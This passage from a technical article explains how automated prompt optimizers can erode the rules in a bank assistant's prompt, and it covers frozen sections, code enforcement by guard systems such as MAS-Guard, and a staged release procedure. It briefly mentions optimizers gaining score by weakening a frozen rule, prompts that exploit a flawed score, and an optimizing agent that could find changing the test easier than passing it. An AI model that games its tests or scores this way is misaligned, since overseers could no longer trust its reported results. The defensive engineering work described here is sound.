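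A hard limit also depends on accurate measurement. CAPO checks averages on its evaluation questions and doesn't guarantee that the true rates are within the limits. When its developers added noise to the measurements that guide the weights, prompts in two of the three domains broke at least one limit. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* aims to guarantee that the chosen prompt meets the risk limit with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ at 5%, the procedure would choose a prompt above the limit at most one time in 20.

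### Text the optimizer may not touch

SPLICE, an optimizer from Amazon Web Services, lets developers freeze sections of a prompt. It permits only one version of each frozen section, so the text can't change, whether or not the proposer follows instructions.

Acharya and colleagues tested this in the stress test mentioned earlier. They had a model classify the sentiment of short texts and added seven clauses to its prompt, one of which required it to escalate any text that mentioned "film" or "movie". That clause applied to 26% of the examples, and obeying it lowered accuracy because the score counted only the sentiment label. They ran the same optimizer with the clauses frozen, with every section editable, with the whole prompt as one editable block, and with an editable prompt containing the instruction "do not edit".

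The three editable versions finished about 10 points higher than the frozen version on accuracy, but about 17 points lower on a score that also counted the clauses. Freezing the clauses therefore worked much better than asking the optimizer to preserve them. But compliance with the frozen clause still fell from 96.5% under the seed prompt to 66.8%, even though its wording hadn't changed.

A likely reason is that freezing a rule doesn't remove the incentive to break it. The optimizer could no longer delete the clause, but it could still gain accuracy from edits to the surrounding text that made the model follow the clause less often. The bank's R3 fails in the same way when "Always give a definite answer" appears elsewhere. Pinning a rule worked better in the experiments on agents' summaries, where nothing rewarded the summarizer for weakening it. Acharya and colleagues don't know which neighbouring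 edits were responsible, and they tested one model with three runs per version.

Freezing may also cost accuracy. Acharya and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about how edits combine, that the loss is at most

(1/γ) × the sum, over the frozen sections, of the best gain from editing that section alone.

The number γ is 1 when gains from separate edits add up and smaller when edits help each other. In the earlier example, dropping R3 raised the bank's score by 3 points. If that were the best edit to R3, and no edit to the other rules gained anything, freezing all five rules would lower the score by at most 3 points at γ = 1. The bank should want to give up those 3 points, since they come from guessing. There is no way yet to estimate γ for a real prompt.

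A "protected" section can still change. *SkillOpt* (2026) blocks ordinary edits to one section of its document, but a slower process may rewrite that section at the end of each pass through the training data. The rewrite must pass the same score-based gate as any other edit, which gives little protection to a rule that the score doesn't measure.

### Enforcement by code

For R2, the bank can have its transfer tool reject any payment that breaks the rule, even if the optimizer has rewritten the prompt badly.

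*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a general system of this kind from Oracle. The system intercepts user messages, tool calls and messages between agents, and either allows each one, returns it to the agent with feedback, asks the user to confirm, or blocks it. If checks disagree, the strictest decision applies. Ordinary code checks whatever it can, such as permitted tools and message formats, and a separate language model judges the rest.

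Across six benchmarks of attacks on agents, MAS-Guard reduced successful attacks by 71.5% to 86.3%, depending on the agent's model. With Grok-4.3, the agents' success rate on harmless tasks fell only from 59.0% to 58.4%. Another guard in the same comparison reduced it to 26.3%, so a bank has to measure this effect for itself. The evidence is indirect because the tests involved attackers, not weakened prompts.

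The bank couldn't rely on the model-based part to enforce R2. The check for unintended tool calls tests whether an action fits the user's request. It doesn't consider the business's own rules, doesn't count missing confirmation wording as a violation by itself, and allows ambiguous cases. If a user writes "Send 800 euros to my landlord," the transfer fits the request, so the bank needs separate code to enforce the 500-euro threshold.

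Code can also handle R4 and R5, by attaching a standard warning to any quoted rate and by counting words. R1 and R3 concern the meaning of a reply, so a guard for them needs another model with its own prompt. Kachuee and colleagues used an optimizing agent to write such prompts, with a limit of 1% on false alarms. The agent could not modify the evaluation code. This precaution matters for any optimizer that works as an agent, because changing the test can be easier than writing a prompt that passes it.

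If p' has weakened R2, the transfer tool will start blocking payments and customers will see failed transfers. The bank should log every block and treat a sudden rise in blocks after a release as a sign that the new prompt has weakened the rule.

### What current tools offer

In DSPy, GEPA's documented settings include no list of constraints, no limits and no protected text. A developer can still build most of the five designs from other settings:

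- The metric can return zero for a violation and explain it in words, which gives an in-loop gate.
- A custom proposer can control the length, format and structure of new instructions. The documentation presents this as an advanced feature and recommends the default for most users.
- A custom selector can choose which prompts in a program GEPA rewrites, so a developer could leave out one that holds only rules.
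- A setting that is off by default returns every candidate with its score on each validation question, so the developer can apply a selection gate afterwards.

A developer can also keep the rules in a separate piece of text that code adds to every prompt. The code must add this text during optimization too, or GEPA will tune the instructions for a model that isn't following the rules.

According to the examples page of the GEPA project, *Showcase*, Google offers GEPA in its open-source Agent Development Kit and on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The page quotes Google's documentation, which describes refining an agent's main instructions "by evaluating them against your test suite". This process protects a rule only as far as the test suite tests for it. A guide from OpenAI combines GEPA with human review and LLM judges. The tool BAML supports several objectives at once, listed as accuracy,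 speed and tokens.

Published deployments mostly report gains on the target metric. The clearest exception is Instacart, which scored its shopping assistant against a rubric that included safety and compliance. Its score on that part rose by 12 points when it optimized the prompts of several agents together instead of one at a time. Instacart also found that optimizing agents separately could introduce false statements in the combined system. Dropbox reported that malformed output from one small model fell from 40% to under 3%. Nubank, a bank, used GEPA on the prompts of its LLM judges and reported the judges' accuracy on customer-support evaluations, along with customer satisfaction and the share of problems customers solved themselves. GEPA's developers selected these success stories, and none of the summaries mentions comparing compliance with each rule under the old and new prompts.

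### A release procedure for the bank

The bank can combine the designs, starting with the cheapest checks.

1. **Prepare from p.** A person lists the rules in the seed prompt, sets a margin and a limit for each, and approves tests written from p. The final probes stay hidden from the optimizer.
2. **Move what it can into code.** The transfer tool enforces R2, and other code adds the interest-rate warning and counts words.
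3. **Optimize with the rules frozen.** The scored questions include some that the documents don't answer, with abstention marked as correct, and some forbidden requests. The search uses limits instead of one weighted sum.
4. **Compare the texts.** Code confirms that all five rules are intact. A judge checks each new line against each rule, and a person reads the lines it flags and any new restrictions.
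5. **Test behaviour under both prompts.** The tests run on the whole program, with a simulated transfer tool and with the code from step 2 recording violations without correcting them.
6. **Run the final probes once, on one chosen prompt.** The bank deploys p' only if every rule is within its margin and limit.
7. **Release gradually and keep watching.** The new prompt first runs on copies of real conversations without replying to customers or moving money.

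The last step follows Zhou's *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (2026), which draws on earlier guidance and experience with an assistant for clinical research. Zhou recommends running such a "shadow" version first, then monitoring refusal rates and user feedback. Zhou also recommends rerunning a fixed set of regression tests whenever the prompt, the model or the documents change, and agreeing in advance which results block a release.

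The next table applies the steps to the damaged p' from the start, plus an invented new line, "Refuse any question that mentions shares."

| Step | R1 softened | R2 made vague | R3 contradicted | R4 deleted | New line on shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code at run time | No | Blocks the transfer | No | Adds the warning | No |
| Frozen text | Prevents it | Prevents it | No | Prevents it | No |
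| Text comparison | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it if the judge links the two lines | Catches it | Catches it if a person reads new restrictions |
| Tests under both prompts | Catch it | Catch it | Catch it | Catch it | Harmless questions catch it |

In this example the behavioural tests catch every loss because all the losses are large, but the other steps are still useful. Text comparison takes few model calls and shows which line to fix, and the code works even in conversations that no tester thought of. R1 and R3 are the weak points because no simple code can enforce them, and new text can undermine them even if their wording is frozen. Most of the bank's probes should target these two.

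If p' fails at step 5, the bank can remove a suspicious line and repeat the tests. Researchers used a similar cleanup on optimized prompts that exploited a flawed score. If p' fails at step 6, the bank must test the repaired prompt on fresh final probes. When it has no fresh probes left, the bank should keep p, as the selection gate did on HotpotQA, and give up the extra accuracy.
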